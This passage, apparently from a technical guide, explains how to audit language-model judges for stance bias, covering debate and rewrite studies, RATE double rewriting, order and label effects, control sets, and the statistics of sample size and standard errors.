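| Less attacking | With the writer's prior (53.6% to 46.4%) | 0.0027 |

The models won more debates when arguing for the side they believed, but wrote clearer, more relevant and better-supported arguments for the other side. With 1,740 pairs, a preference of only about 55% to 45% is enough to give a p-value below 0.0001, so such a small p-value does not necessarily mean a large difference in quality.

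Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against a belief may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as lying sometimes does in people, though they doubt how far the comparison applies to language models. A simpler possible explanation is that the debate results are partly a stance effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to decide which position was right, not who had argued better, and it chose the same position in an average of 84.5% of the 24 judgments on each question. Some questions were easy, such as whether a personal trainer should claim certifications he doesn't have. If Haiku favored the same positions as the debaters on most of the questions, each debater would win more often on its own side even with equally good arguments.

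GPT-5-chat's own positions could also have affected the quality comparison, a question Carro and colleagues leave open. If its positions matched those of the four models on most questions, it was choosing arguments against its own positions, which would make the quality difference more convincing. Human ratings would help settle this, but the study had none.

For an auditor, the danger is greatest when the judge's own model also writes the answers. Suppose a judge gives answers that agree with its prior an extra 0.5 points, and the writer shares that prior but produces arguments against it that are worth 0.3 points more. The measured gap is only 0.2. With a writer that holds the opposite prior, the better arguments are on the judge's side and the gap rises to 0.8. In general, if δ is the true stance effect and u is the advantage of arguing against one's prior,

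$$\text{gap (writer shares the judge's prior)}=\delta-u$$

$$\text{gap (writer holds the opposite prior)}=\delta+u$$

The average of the two is δ, here 0.5, so using writers from both sides removes the problem as long as u is about the same for each. The average still works if u is negative, which happens when writers do better on their own side.

### Rewriting twice to remove the rewriter's polish

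When a language model rewrites a person's answer to take the opposite position, it also tidies the spelling, grammar and structure. Comparing the two answers therefore measures the combined effect of the stance and the tidying. Reber and colleagues developed RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) to separate these effects in audits of reward models.

Suppose the auditor starts with an answer in favour of the congestion charge, and the reward model scores it 7.2. A language model rewrites the answer to oppose the charge, and the new version scores 7.0. The naive estimate of the effect of supporting the charge is 7.2 − 7.0 = 0.2 points. In RATE, the language model then rewrites the opposing version to support the charge again, and this second rewrite scores 7.6. The auditor compares only the two rewrites, which gives a corrected estimate of 7.6 − 7.0 = 0.6 points.

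In symbols, if R is the score and Re(y, side) is answer y rewritten to take the given side, the corrected effect for an answer y that starts out in favour is

$$R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,\text{against}),\text{for})\big)-R\big(\text{Re}(y,\text{against})\big)$$

The original and the second rewrite take the same side, so the 0.4-point difference in their scores comes from polish. The opposing version has this polish too, and would have scored about 6.6 without it. When an answer starts out against the charge, the auditor rewrites it to be in favour and then back again, and subtracts the second rewrite's score from the first rewrite's. The overall estimate averages over both kinds of starting answer.

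If the auditor started with an unpolished opposing answer that scored 6.6, its rewrite in favour would score 7.6, and the naive effect would be 1.0. Averaging this with the 0.2 from the other direction gives the correct value of 0.6. An even mix of starting answers can therefore fix the naive method only if both sides need the same amount of polish. If the opposing originals were already well written and scored 7.0, the naive average would be 0.4.

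RATE assumes that the rewriter's incidental changes are the same, on average, in both directions, and that they add the same number of points whichever side the answer takes. If both assumptions hold, their effect cancels out when the auditor subtracts one rewrite's score from the other's.

The assumption about direction is the more doubtful one for political or moral positions. Suppose the rewriter hedges whenever it argues against the charge, and this lowers the score by 0.3 points. Without the hedging, the opposing version would have scored 7.3, and the true effect would be 0.3 instead of 0.6. Rewriting twice can't correct this, because the hedges appear in only one of the two versions. The same is true if the rewriter finds better evidence for one side.

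Polishing two answers equally can also raise their scores by different amounts. Mahoney's referees noticed an impossible detail more often when they disliked the results. If a judge likewise noticed more errors in answers it disagreed with, correcting errors would raise those answers' scores more, so the score gap between two polished answers would be smaller than the gap between two unpolished ones.

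Reber and colleagues tested RATE on a property that shouldn't affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added spelling mistakes only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6 with its mistakes, −5.6 after a rewrite that changed the opening word, and −5.6 after a second rewrite that restored the vowel. The naive method would estimate that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, while RATE correctly estimates no effect. Over the whole set, the naive estimate grew less accurate as they added more mistakes, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

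In another test, they used a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative and measured how much a review's length affected the model's output. The effect should again be close to zero. They selected sets of 9,374 reviews, with longer reviews more likely to be positive in each successive set. The RATE estimate stayed about the same across the sets, while the single-rewrite estimate started close to zero and drifted downwards.

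These tests are good evidence that double rewriting removes the effect of spelling corrections and similar changes. But a vowel or a few extra sentences are much easier to change than the position of an argument, and the rewriter has no obvious reason to prefer one direction when changing them. An auditor can adapt the spelling test by adding mistakes only to the answers in favour of each proposal and checking whether the corrected effect stays the same. This would show whether the effects of polishing cancel out, but not whether the rewriter argues equally well for both sides. Reber and colleagues spent only about $60 rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice.

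### Checking the pairs

The auditor should check the answers before the judge scores any of them, whatever method produced them. The easiest checks are counts of words, statistics, citations, concessions and hedging words, and a readability formula based on word and sentence length. A word limit does not ensure equal length, because one side may use 60 of its 100 words and the other all of them. Small differences within pairs are harmless if they go in both directions across the set. But if the memos against the judge's prior are longer in 34 of 40 pairs, the auditor should edit them.

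These counts don't measure whether the reasoning is equally good, so the auditor also needs human raters. The raters will see which side a memo takes, but they don't need to know who wrote it, what the judge's prior is or how the judge scored it. Since raters have their own stances, the auditor should recruit equal numbers of supporters and opponents of each position. Suppose supporters of the charge give the memo in favour a 7 and the memo against a 5, while opponents give them a 5 and a 6. The gaps are +2 and −1. If the two groups are equally partial, the average gap of +0.5 means the memo in favour is slightly better written.

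However, human ratings of argument quality can be very unreliable. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which legal argument in each of 180 pairs was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 pairs. If both had chosen by tossing a coin, they would have been expected to agree on about 90, with about an 8% chance of agreeing on 100 or more. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.116, where 0 means they agreed no more than chance would predict and 1 means they always agreed.

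Both arguments in each of these pairs supported the same party, so the graduates' opinions about who should win can't explain why they disagreed. In a stance pair, those opinions would be another source of disagreement. However, capable models wrote all the arguments, and many pairs may have been so close in quality that neither argument was clearly better.

More raters help, but slowly. If we treat kappa as the correlation r between two raters, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k raters:

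$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With r = 0.116, ten raters reach a reliability of 0.57, and it takes about thirty to reach 0.80. Few auditors can afford thirty raters for every pair. With two or three, the ratings are too unreliable to justify dropping individual pairs, but the auditor can still average them over all pairs to see whether one side's answers are consistently better.

Unreliable raters also make a set of pairs look more balanced than it is, because random choices pull the result towards an even split. The auditor can test for this by adding a few pairs in which one memo has a deliberate flaw, such as a total that doesn't match its figures. If the raters don't mark the flawed memos down, an even split on the other pairs is little evidence that those pairs are balanced.

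Pairs of answers that people find equal may differ in ways that affect a model's judgment. Suttle and Lillis's judge models consistently rated GPT-4o the least persuasive of the four advocates, but neither graduate ranked it last. Some property of its writing led the models, but not the graduates, to judge it less persuasive. If the answers on one side had more of that property, human raters might not notice.

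Finally, the auditor needs to confirm that each answer still supports its intended side. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 the topic and the text, but not the intended side, and had it estimate what proportion of the text supported each position. They counted a text as successful only if all of it supported the intended side. People then checked every text that GPT-4 had rejected and a random selection of those it had accepted. Radharapu and colleagues used another copy of the writing model to check that neither answer conceded to the other. This takes less work, but the copy may miss the same weaknesses as the original.

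A memo with a concession should not be entirely on one side, so an auditor can require the two memos to have a similar split, such as 85% for the intended position and 15% against. The checker should preferably be a different model from both the writer and the judge. A person should also read the rewritten answers for contradictions, because the review that called a film the best and gave it a 2 would probably pass an automatic check of its position.

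## Running the judge and controlling for order and format

It's best to test the matched answers first with the format, rubric and scale that the judge will use in deployment, because a lean that appears only in pairwise choices matters little for a judge that only gives single scores. Testing the other format as well is a useful check, since pairwise comparison and single scoring can hide or exaggerate a stance effect in different ways.

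### Scores and choices

Rounding can hide a stance effect in pointwise scores. Suppose a judge would give one memo 8.4 and the other 7.6 if it could use decimals. On a whole-number scale both get an 8, and the 0.8-point gap disappears. Repeating the call helps only if the judge's score varies between runs, so that 8s and 9s average to about 8.4.

Scores can also bunch at the top of the scale. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each and score each answer 50 times. The two sets of answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so a judge biased toward one side could have raised that side's average by less than a point. If a pilot run produces mostly 9s and 10s, the auditor needs a stricter rubric or a longer scale.

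Pairwise choice has the opposite problem, because it can make a small preference look large. In Yagubyan's experiment, the two answers' scores differed by an average of 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet on the median question each judge chose the same verdict in about 95% of runs. The win rate measures how consistent a preference is rather than how large it is, so a judge that prefers one memo by a tenth of a point every time will give it a 100% win rate.

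A forced choice also enlarges differences that the auditor didn't intend. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested judges on answers with added features that judges tend to like but that don't improve quality. These features flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences and 9% of absolute scores. If the memos for the charge sound slightly more confident, pairwise choice is more likely than absolute scoring to make that look like a stance effect. Allowing ties helps a little. Radharapu and colleagues found that models rarely stayed neutral unless the prompt offered neutrality as an option, but that pairwise judges were generally more decisive than pointwise ones even when they could declare a tie.

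Pairwise choice does have a large advantage in reliability. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), four judges compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline. The variance from judges disagreeing about particular systems was about a hundredth of the variance between the systems. However, pairwise choice introduced a new source of error, the order of the two answers.

When pairwise choices show a stance effect but pointwise scores don't, the auditor should check whether the scores were bunched or rounded before concluding that the preference is too small to matter.

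### Separating stance from order

Let X be the stance that matches the judge's prior. Write P₁ for the chance that the judge picks the X answer when it comes first, and P₂ for the chance when it comes second. Suppose that the stance adds s to the chance of picking X in either order, and that coming first adds o while coming second subtracts o. Then

$$P_1=0.5+s+o,\qquad P_2=0.5+s-o$$

Adding the two equations cancels o, and subtracting them cancels s:

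$$\text{stance effect}=s=\frac{P_1+P_2}{2}-0.5,\qquad \text{order effect}=o=\frac{P_1-P_2}{2}$$

Suppose the judge is biased toward the congestion charge and picks the memo supporting it 80% of the time when that memo comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. The stance effect is (0.80 + 0.50)/2 − 0.5 = 0.15, and the order effect is (0.80 − 0.50)/2 = 0.15. An auditor who always put the supporting memo first would report a lean of 0.30, twice the true value, while one who always put it second would report no lean.

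The additive model is inaccurate when pick rates are near 0 or 1. If a judge picks X 98% of the time when X comes second, putting X first can raise that rate by only two percentage points, so the order effect will look small however strongly the judge favours the first slot. The stance formula is still useful because it gives the judge's average preference over the two orders. A judge that responds only to order gets a stance score of exactly zero. If the prompt allows ties, each tie counts as half a pick.

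### Why every pair needs both orders

A design that needs fewer judgments shows each pair once and alternates the order from one topic to the next. X then comes first as often as it comes second, but the order effect is mixed with the effect of the topic. Suppose an audit has equal numbers of transport and tax questions, and X comes first in all the transport pairs and second in all the tax pairs. A judge that favors whichever side comes first would then appear to favor X on transport and disfavor it on tax.

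| Topic | True stance effect | Order effect | Order used | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 0.20 | 0.25 | X first | 0.45 |
| Tax | 0 | 0.05 | X second | −0.05 |
| **Average** | **0.10** | | | **0.20** |

The average is twice the true effect, even though X comes first exactly half the time. Alternation gives the right average only if the order effect is the same size on both groups of topics, and even then the result for each topic is wrong. There is good reason to doubt that it is. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, the first slot's advantage averaged 8.6 points, with a standard deviation of 7.3 between systems, and reached 25 points for one of them.

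Choosing the order at random for each pair would remove the error from order on average over many topics, but it would add noise. Radharapu and colleagues alternated the order in half of the cases when they tested judges, but ran both orders when they tested debates. Writing and checking a mirrored pair takes far more work than one more call to the judge, so an auditor gains little by skipping the second order.

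The auditor then has to handle pairs on which the judge changes its choice after the swap. With P₁ = 0.80, P₂ = 0.50 and one independent call per order, the results would look like this:

| What the judge picks | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The X answer both times | 40% |
| The other answer both times | 10% |
| Whichever answer comes first | 40% |
| Whichever answer comes second | 10% |

Researchers often call the last two rows ties. Counting each tie as half a pick still gives a stance effect of 0.15, but the judge then appears to have no preference in half of the pairs. The label also hides that the judge favoured the first slot four times as often as the second. Dropping these pairs is worse, because X then wins 80% of the remaining pairs and the stance effect appears to be 0.30.

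Ties lose more information when the auditor repeats each order and keeps only the majority verdict. If P₁ is 0.95 and P₂ is 0.45, the majority changes with the order and the pair becomes a tie, even though the judge's average preference is 0.20 in favour of X. It's better to keep the proportions.

### How large order effects are

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) collected over 150,000 evaluations from 15 judges in *Judging the Judges*, a different paper from the training experiment of the same name described earlier. They used MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions, and DevBench, a set of software development tasks. They first repeated a sample of comparisons unchanged to measure how much the verdicts varied by chance, then swapped the order of the answers across both sets.

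| Judge | Agreement on repeat, MT-Bench | Same winner after swap, MT-Bench | Same winner after swap, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97% | 82% | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 82% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 76% | 80% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97% | 62% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 89% | 57% | 23% |

GPT-4o almost always repeated its verdict when nothing changed, but on MT-Bench it failed to pick the same winner about a quarter of the time when the order of the answers was swapped. Repeating a comparison in one order therefore won't reveal an order effect. The direction of the effect also depended on the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no preference between the first and second positions on MT-Bench but favoured the second on DevBench, so an auditor can't measure the order effect on one task and subtract it on another.

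Judges changed their verdicts most often when the two answers were close in quality. In a stance-swap audit, the auditor deliberately makes the two answers equally good, so an order effect that is modest on an ordinary benchmark could be much larger on stance pairs.

However, the evidence for this pattern is partly circular. Shi and colleagues estimated the quality gap from the judges' own win rates, counting each inconsistent verdict as half a win for each side. Frequent inconsistency therefore makes the estimated gap smaller, whatever the real difference in quality. Huang's moral dilemmas provide cleaner support, because Huang measured models' stances separately from their yes-or-no answers. The form of the question changed those answers most on dilemmas where the model was close to indifferent.

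The judges in the table are old, but order effects persist in newer models. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges in March and April 2026. They measured position bias as the absolute value of the order effect defined above. On MT-Bench it was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4, 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B both had test-retest reliability above 0.95.

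Both orders are still needed when the value is near zero, because a judge that favours the first slot on half the topics and the second slot on the rest would also average zero. Counting changed verdicts pair by pair would expose this. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) did so on 1,120 pairs and found that the verdicts from the two orders disagreed 25.3% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

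### Labels and yes-or-no verdicts

Running both orders cancels the effect of a label only if the label stays with the position. If the prompt always labels the first memo "A" and the second "B", each memo gets each label once. If it labels them "For" and "Against", the labels move with the memos, and any preference the judge has for one of those words looks like a stance effect.

*An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024) shows how much the labels for each side can affect a judge's choices. GPT-3.5 picked the winners of online debates from a set in which each side had won half the time. In debates where the Pro side spoke last, it chose Con 39% of the time when Pro was labeled A and Con was labeled B, but 63% of the time when the labels were 1 and −1. The side that spoke last also had an advantage. With the A and B labels, Con's share rose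 from 39% to 67% when Con spoke last. An auditor should therefore present two separate memos rather than an exchange in which one side replies to the other.

GPT-3.5 still favoured Pro after Liu and colleagues shuffled both labels and positions. They suggest it may have tended to agree with the debate topic. An auditor can test for this by stating half the questions the other way round, so that the memo against the charge supports a proposal to keep the roads free.

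GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but Huang found similar problems in recent models over 1.35 million trials. Huang asked each model whether it approved of a course of action and, in a separate call, whether it opposed that action. A model that answers "no" to both has not revealed a stance. The word itself, its place in the printed list of options, or the meaning of a negative verdict could have biased the model towards "no".

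Huang separated them with a crossed design, one that runs every combination of two or more factors. The first version combined the wording of the question (approve or oppose) with the order of the options ("yes" first or "no" first). Let p₊ be the chance that the model endorses the action when "yes" is the endorsing answer, and p₋ the chance when "no" is. Then

$$z=p_{+}+p_{-}-1,\qquad b=p_{+}-p_{-}$$

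Here z estimates the stance, and b is the effect of the answer format. The algebra is the same as for order, but both numbers are twice as large because Huang's scale runs from −1 to 1.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking off, b was −0.91 when "yes" came first, close to the −1 of a model that answers "no" to everything. A bias towards the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a bias towards the option printed last accounted for the other −0.21. When "no" came first, the two biases partly cancelled, which implies a b of −0.70 + 0.21 = −0.49. Putting "no" first would therefore have reduced the overall bias but not removed it.

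The second version replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label stood for the affirmative verdict. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, with its reasoning effort set to none, had looked almost unbiased on the ordinary flip, which reverses the question but keeps "yes" and "no" (b = −0.08, with an interval that included zero). With neutral labels, it showed a bias of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whichever question it was answering. The bias also appeared with other sets of labels, so it did not depend on the letter A.

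Huang collected moral verdicts, not scores of paired answers, so these effect sizes may not apply to judges of memos. The method still applies, and so does the warning that one balanced flip can miss a bias. The risk is greatest when the question contains the stance, as in "Is the memo for the charge better than the memo against it?" Asking "Which memo is better reasoned, A or B?" avoids giving either memo the affirmative side.

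Some rubrics require a pass-or-fail verdict on each memo. A constant bias towards "pass" affects both memos and partly cancels when they are compared, but if the judge passes nearly everything, the comparison cannot show a stance effect. The judge can instead state its decision in free text for another model to classify, as in Huang's check on the stance measure. In that check, two separate classifying models agreed on 99.3% of the responses that both scored.

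Having the judge reason before it answers does not reliably remove its biases. Luna's bias towards the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.22 as its reasoning setting rose. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, maximum reasoning nearly removed the position effect but left the word effect. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), judges that skipped written reasoning had fewer extreme differences between the two orders.

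Order can also affect pointwise scoring, because a rubric often lists the possible scores with a description of each. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated that list so that every score appeared equally often in every position. On a five-point rubric for news summaries, an unbiased judge would have picked the score in each position about 20% of the time. Gemma-3-27B picked the score in the last position 31% of the time and the one in the first 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to favour the first.

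The judge scores both memos in a stance pair using the same list, so part of this bias cancels in the gap between their scores. The bias can still push both scores towards the top of the scale, where a gap is harder to see. For judges that benefited from changing the order, using three orderings improved agreement with human ratings about two-thirds as much as using ten. An auditor can choose a few orderings at random and use the same ones for both memos.

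### Two control sets

The first control set contains identical answers. In pointwise scoring, the judge scores the same memo again in a new session, and the typical difference between the two scores is the noise floor. In pairwise scoring, the auditor repeats some comparisons in the same order to see how often the verdict changes. The auditor can also put the same memo in both slots, so that any preference must come from the slot or its label.

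The noise floor can be high. Yagubyan's judges departed from their own majority verdict in 13.6% of runs on average, at the default temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. On 28% of the questions they did so in more than a fifth of runs. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the average to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other, so even a supposedly fixed judge needs this control. (The next section covers how many runs an audit needs.)

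The second control set contains pairs of memos that take the same stance but differ in quality. Without it, an audit can't distinguish an even-handed judge from one that ignores the text, since a judge that gives every memo a 7 also has a stance effect of zero.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) took 500 medical conversations, each with one criterion from a rubric. For each criterion, a small language model wrote one response meant to meet it and another meant to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, should have passed the first and failed the second, but it did so in only 37.7% of the 493 valid pairs.

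Bagaria and colleagues also kept the response the same and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for responses from one model and 32.2% for responses from another. Some of these failures to change may be due to the test materials, because a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the reversed responses and criteria, and a qualitative check could have missed pairs that weren't true opposites. The judge was also small and old by 2026 standards. Norman and colleagues found that judges differed widely on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the correct label 96% of the time, and Qwen 3 8B did so 65% of the time.

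To test whether the judge detects flaws, the auditor can copy a memo and introduce one, for example by replacing its main statistic with one about a different policy. The auditor can also reuse the flawed memos that tested the human raters. Some flaws should be subtle, because a judge that detects only severe flaws may still miss the small differences it needs to detect in the audit. If the judge scores the sound and flawed versions alike, a stance effect of zero is not evidence that the judge is fair.

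Adding the same flaw to the memos on both sides can reveal a stance effect that sound memos miss. Suppose a judge scores both sound memos 8, but scores the flawed memo 7 when it agrees with the judge's prior and 5 when it doesn't. The sound pair shows no difference, but the judge deducts three times as many points for the same flaw on the side it disagrees with.

### A run sheet

1. Fix the exact model version, temperature, reasoning setting and rubric before the first call, and record the date of every call. Huang documents a model whose behaviour changed while its name stayed the same. Mix the control pairs in with the stance pairs so that such a change affects both.

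2. Make every judgment in a fresh call with no earlier conversation, and switch off any caching that would return a stored reply. Record how much reasoning the model actually used. At its low-effort setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used none in 96.5% of Huang's calls.

3. For pairwise choices, run both orders of every pair, with neutral labels that stay with the slots. For pointwise scores, show one answer per call and use the same rubric orderings for both sides.

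4. Use several wordings of the judge's instructions, and run every pair under each of them. When Yagubyan reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Report the stance effect for each wording as well as the average, since a lean that appears under only one wording may come from that wording.

5. Log every refusal and unreadable reply, with the stance of the answer that caused it. In the study by Shi and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash failed to return a usable verdict in 96% of its DevBench comparisons, and its consistency score of 92% came from the few that were left. If a judge refuses to score memos on one side more often than on the other, report that difference separately, because leaving out the refusals could hide the judge's strongest reactions.

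6. Save the full text of each prompt and reply, so that someone else can recalculate the scores and check how the auditor counted ties.

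## Estimating the effect and choosing the sample size

For each topic, the auditor subtracts the judge's score for the memo that opposes its prior from its score for the memo that agrees with it, then averages these gaps across topics to estimate the stance effect. The precision of this estimate depends on how much the gaps vary between topics, and they can vary much less than the scores do.

A judge might give both memos on congestion charges an 8 and both memos on nuclear waste a 5, because the evidence on nuclear waste is harder to explain in five paragraphs. Subtracting within each topic removes this difference. If s⁺ is the score of the memo that agrees with the prior and s⁻ the score of the other, the variance of the average gap over n topics is

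$$\frac{\text{Var}(s^{+})+\text{Var}(s^{-})-2\,\text{Cov}(s^{+},s^{-})}{n}$$

The square root of this is the standard error, and the average gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% confidence interval.

Suppose there are 50 topics, the scores on each side have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the two scores on a topic have a correlation of 0.8. Treating the two sides' averages as independent gives a standard error of 0.30, while using the difference between the two scores on each topic gives 0.13. Without pairing, it would take 250 topics to get the same precision. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired differences for comparing two models on the same questions, and the algebra is the same for two memos scored by one judge.

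### Why extra calls don't replace extra topics

Suppose an auditor writes ten pairs of memos on congestion charges and has the judge score each memo 100 times. The 2,000 scores give a precise estimate of the judge's lean on congestion charges but almost no information about its lean on rent control. If the audit is meant to describe the judge's behaviour on policy questions in general, the sample size is the number of topics, which here is one.

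Huang made 1.35 million calls, but each comparison covered at most 18 dilemmas, so Huang calculated the confidence intervals by resampling dilemmas instead of calls. Even with that many calls, GPT-5.6-Luna's bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict had an interval from 0.27 to 0.58.

When there are several pairs per topic, the auditor can average the gaps within each topic and then treat each average as one observation. If some topics have more pairs than others and every pair should count equally, a clustered standard error does the same job. For N pairs in total, with dᵢⱼ the gap for pair j on topic i and d̄ the overall average, it is

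$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_i\Big(\sum_j (d_{ij}-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

The formula adds up the deviations within each topic before squaring them, so the standard error grows when all the pairs on a topic deviate in the same direction. Deviations in different directions mostly cancel.

The correction can be large. Miller calculated a clustered standard error of 1.34 points and an ordinary one of 0.44 for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. An ordinary confidence interval would therefore have been about a third of the proper width. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered standard error was only 10% larger than the ordinary one.

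*JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how judges react to reworded prompts, has a similar structure, with 250 of its items drawn from 50 search topics. Its conclusions stayed the same when the researchers resampled topics instead of items. They also disclose that for two of their four tasks, a script ignored the field recording each item's source, so intervals labelled as grouped by source were grouped by item. An auditor should record the topic of every pair and check that the number of groups in the analysis matches the number of topics, especially with a set as repetitive as TwinViews-13k.

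*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that standard errors clustered by topic tend to be too small when there are few topics. Replacing 1.96 with the corresponding value from the t distribution helps. That value is 2.11 for 18 topics and 2.26 for 10.

Eighteen topics can be enough if the judge will only ever grade memos on those topics, because the auditor then doesn't need to generalise to others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions in *New Report*, a summary of its guidance. In the full guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) ask evaluators to state which kind of claim they are making. Intervals for the wider population are larger because they include the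 uncertainty from choosing the questions. Most stance-swap audits need the larger interval, since developers can rarely list every topic a judge will encounter.

### Where to spend the judge's calls

The gap on a single pair of memos differs from the overall stance effect for three reasons: the judge leans more on some topics than on others, one pair on a topic may suit the judge better than another pair, and the judge's scores change between runs. Let t be the standard deviation of the effect across topics, w the standard deviation across differently worded pairs on the same topic, and s the standard deviation of repeated scores of the same memo. With n topics, k pairs per topic and r scores per memo, the variance of the average gap is

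$$\frac{1}{n}\left[t^2+\frac{1}{k}\left(w^2+\frac{2s^2}{r}\right)\right]$$

The scoring noise counts twice because each gap uses two scores. Repeating the scoring reduces only the s² term. Writing more pairs per topic reduces the s² and w² terms, and adding topics reduces every term.

Suppose t = 1, w = 0.8 and s = 0.6, all in points on a ten-point scale.

| Topics (n) | Pairs per topic (k) | Scores per memo (r) | Total scores | Standard error |
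|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.217 |
| 50 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.185 |
| 50 | 4 | 1 | 400 | 0.164 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 0.154 |
| 18 | 50 | 100 | 180,000 | 0.237 |

Doubling the number of topics improves precision more than scoring every memo ten times, and uses a fifth as many calls. It also improves precision more than writing four pairs on each of the original topics, which requires 200 pairs instead of 100. The last row has 1,800 times as many scores as the first but is less precise.

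*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that needs no judge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. For a fixed number of calls, the best plan was to use every available question before varying the prompt. Reallocating calls this way roughly halved the error.

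However, calls to the judge may be the cheapest part of a stance-swap audit. If writing and checking a pair costs $20 and a score costs one cent, scoring each memo five times instead of once gives the same precision for about 24% less money, because the auditor needs fewer pairs. The cheapest design in this example scores each memo about 21 times, but it still saves only 28% compared with scoring once.

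Repeats are also less useful when the judge keeps making the same mistake. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, combined repeated votes from the same judge. On deliberately tricky answer pairs, the errors of repeated Qwen3 votes had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the majority of five votes raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

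Miller warns against setting the temperature to zero to remove scoring noise, unless the judge will run at that temperature. Suppose a judge's chance of choosing the memo it agrees with is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across topics. Those chances have a variance of 1/12. At temperature zero, every chance above 50% becomes 100% and every chance below 50% becomes 0%, which raises the variance to 1/4. A single run at the normal temperature also has a total variance of 1/4, so setting the temperature to zero doesn't reduce the variance, and it stops repeated calls from helping.

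If the judge gives its verdict without reasoning first and the developer's interface shows the probability of each option, the auditor can use those probabilities instead of repeated verdicts. This sets s to zero without changing the judge's behaviour. In the example above, it would reduce the standard error for 50 topics from 0.217 to 0.181 with no repeats.

### How many topics an audit needs

To plan the number of topics, the auditor needs to know how large an effect the audit should be able to detect. A common standard is that an unbiased judge should produce a significant result only 5% of the time, and a judge with the effect in question should produce one at least 80% of the time. The required number of topics is then

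$$n=7.85\left(\frac{\text{SD}}{\text{effect}}\right)^2$$

where SD is the standard deviation of the topic averages. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% error rate and 0.84 from the 80% detection rate. With an SD of 1.5, close to the 1.54 that the earlier values of t, w and s give for one pair per topic, detecting an effect of 0.5 points takes 71 topics. Detecting an effect of 0.2 takes 442.

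The same rule gives the smallest effect that an existing set of topics can detect 80% of the time. With an SD of 1.5, that effect is 0.59 points for 50 topics and about one point for 18. An auditor who has only 18 topics and cares about half-point effects should find more topics before collecting any scores.

Topics where the judge departs from its usual political side are often scarce. Using more pairs per topic can partly make up for a shortage of topics. With the earlier values of t, w and s, detecting a half-point effect takes 75 topics with one pair each, or 43 topics with four pairs each. The second design needs 172 pairs instead of 75, so it is worthwhile only if the extra topics don't exist.

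The SD usually comes from a pilot. Suppose the auditor writes two pairs on each of 15 topics and has the judge score every memo twice (r = 2). The variance between repeated scores of the same memo gives s², say 0.36. If the gaps of the two pairs on a topic have a variance of 1.00, subtracting the scoring noise, 2s²/r = 0.36, leaves w² = 0.64. If the topic averages have a variance of 1.50, the pairs and their scores contribute 1.00/2 = 0.50 of it, because each average covers two pairs, so t² = 1.50 − 0.50 = 1.00.

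A pilot this small can easily underestimate the SD by 20%, which would make the planned number of topics 36% too low, so it's sensible to add a margin. Mistakes in the formula's inputs can matter just as much. In an example comparing two models, Miller calculates that 969 questions are needed. He uses a variance of 1/9, but his own formula gives 1/12 with his assumed correlation of 0.5, so the answer should be 727.

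*Best Practice* (2026), published by NAAIMES, a network of ten governments that work on AI measurement, also advises evaluators to choose the number of items and trials by weighing statistical power against the budget.

### Tests for choices and for uneven data

For pairwise choices, each pair scores 1 if the judge picks the memo it agrees with in both orders, 0 if it picks the other memo both times, and 0.5 if its choice changes with the order. Suppose 60 topics with one pair each produce 17 ones, 5 zeros and 38 halves. The average is 0.60, so the stance effect is 0.10.

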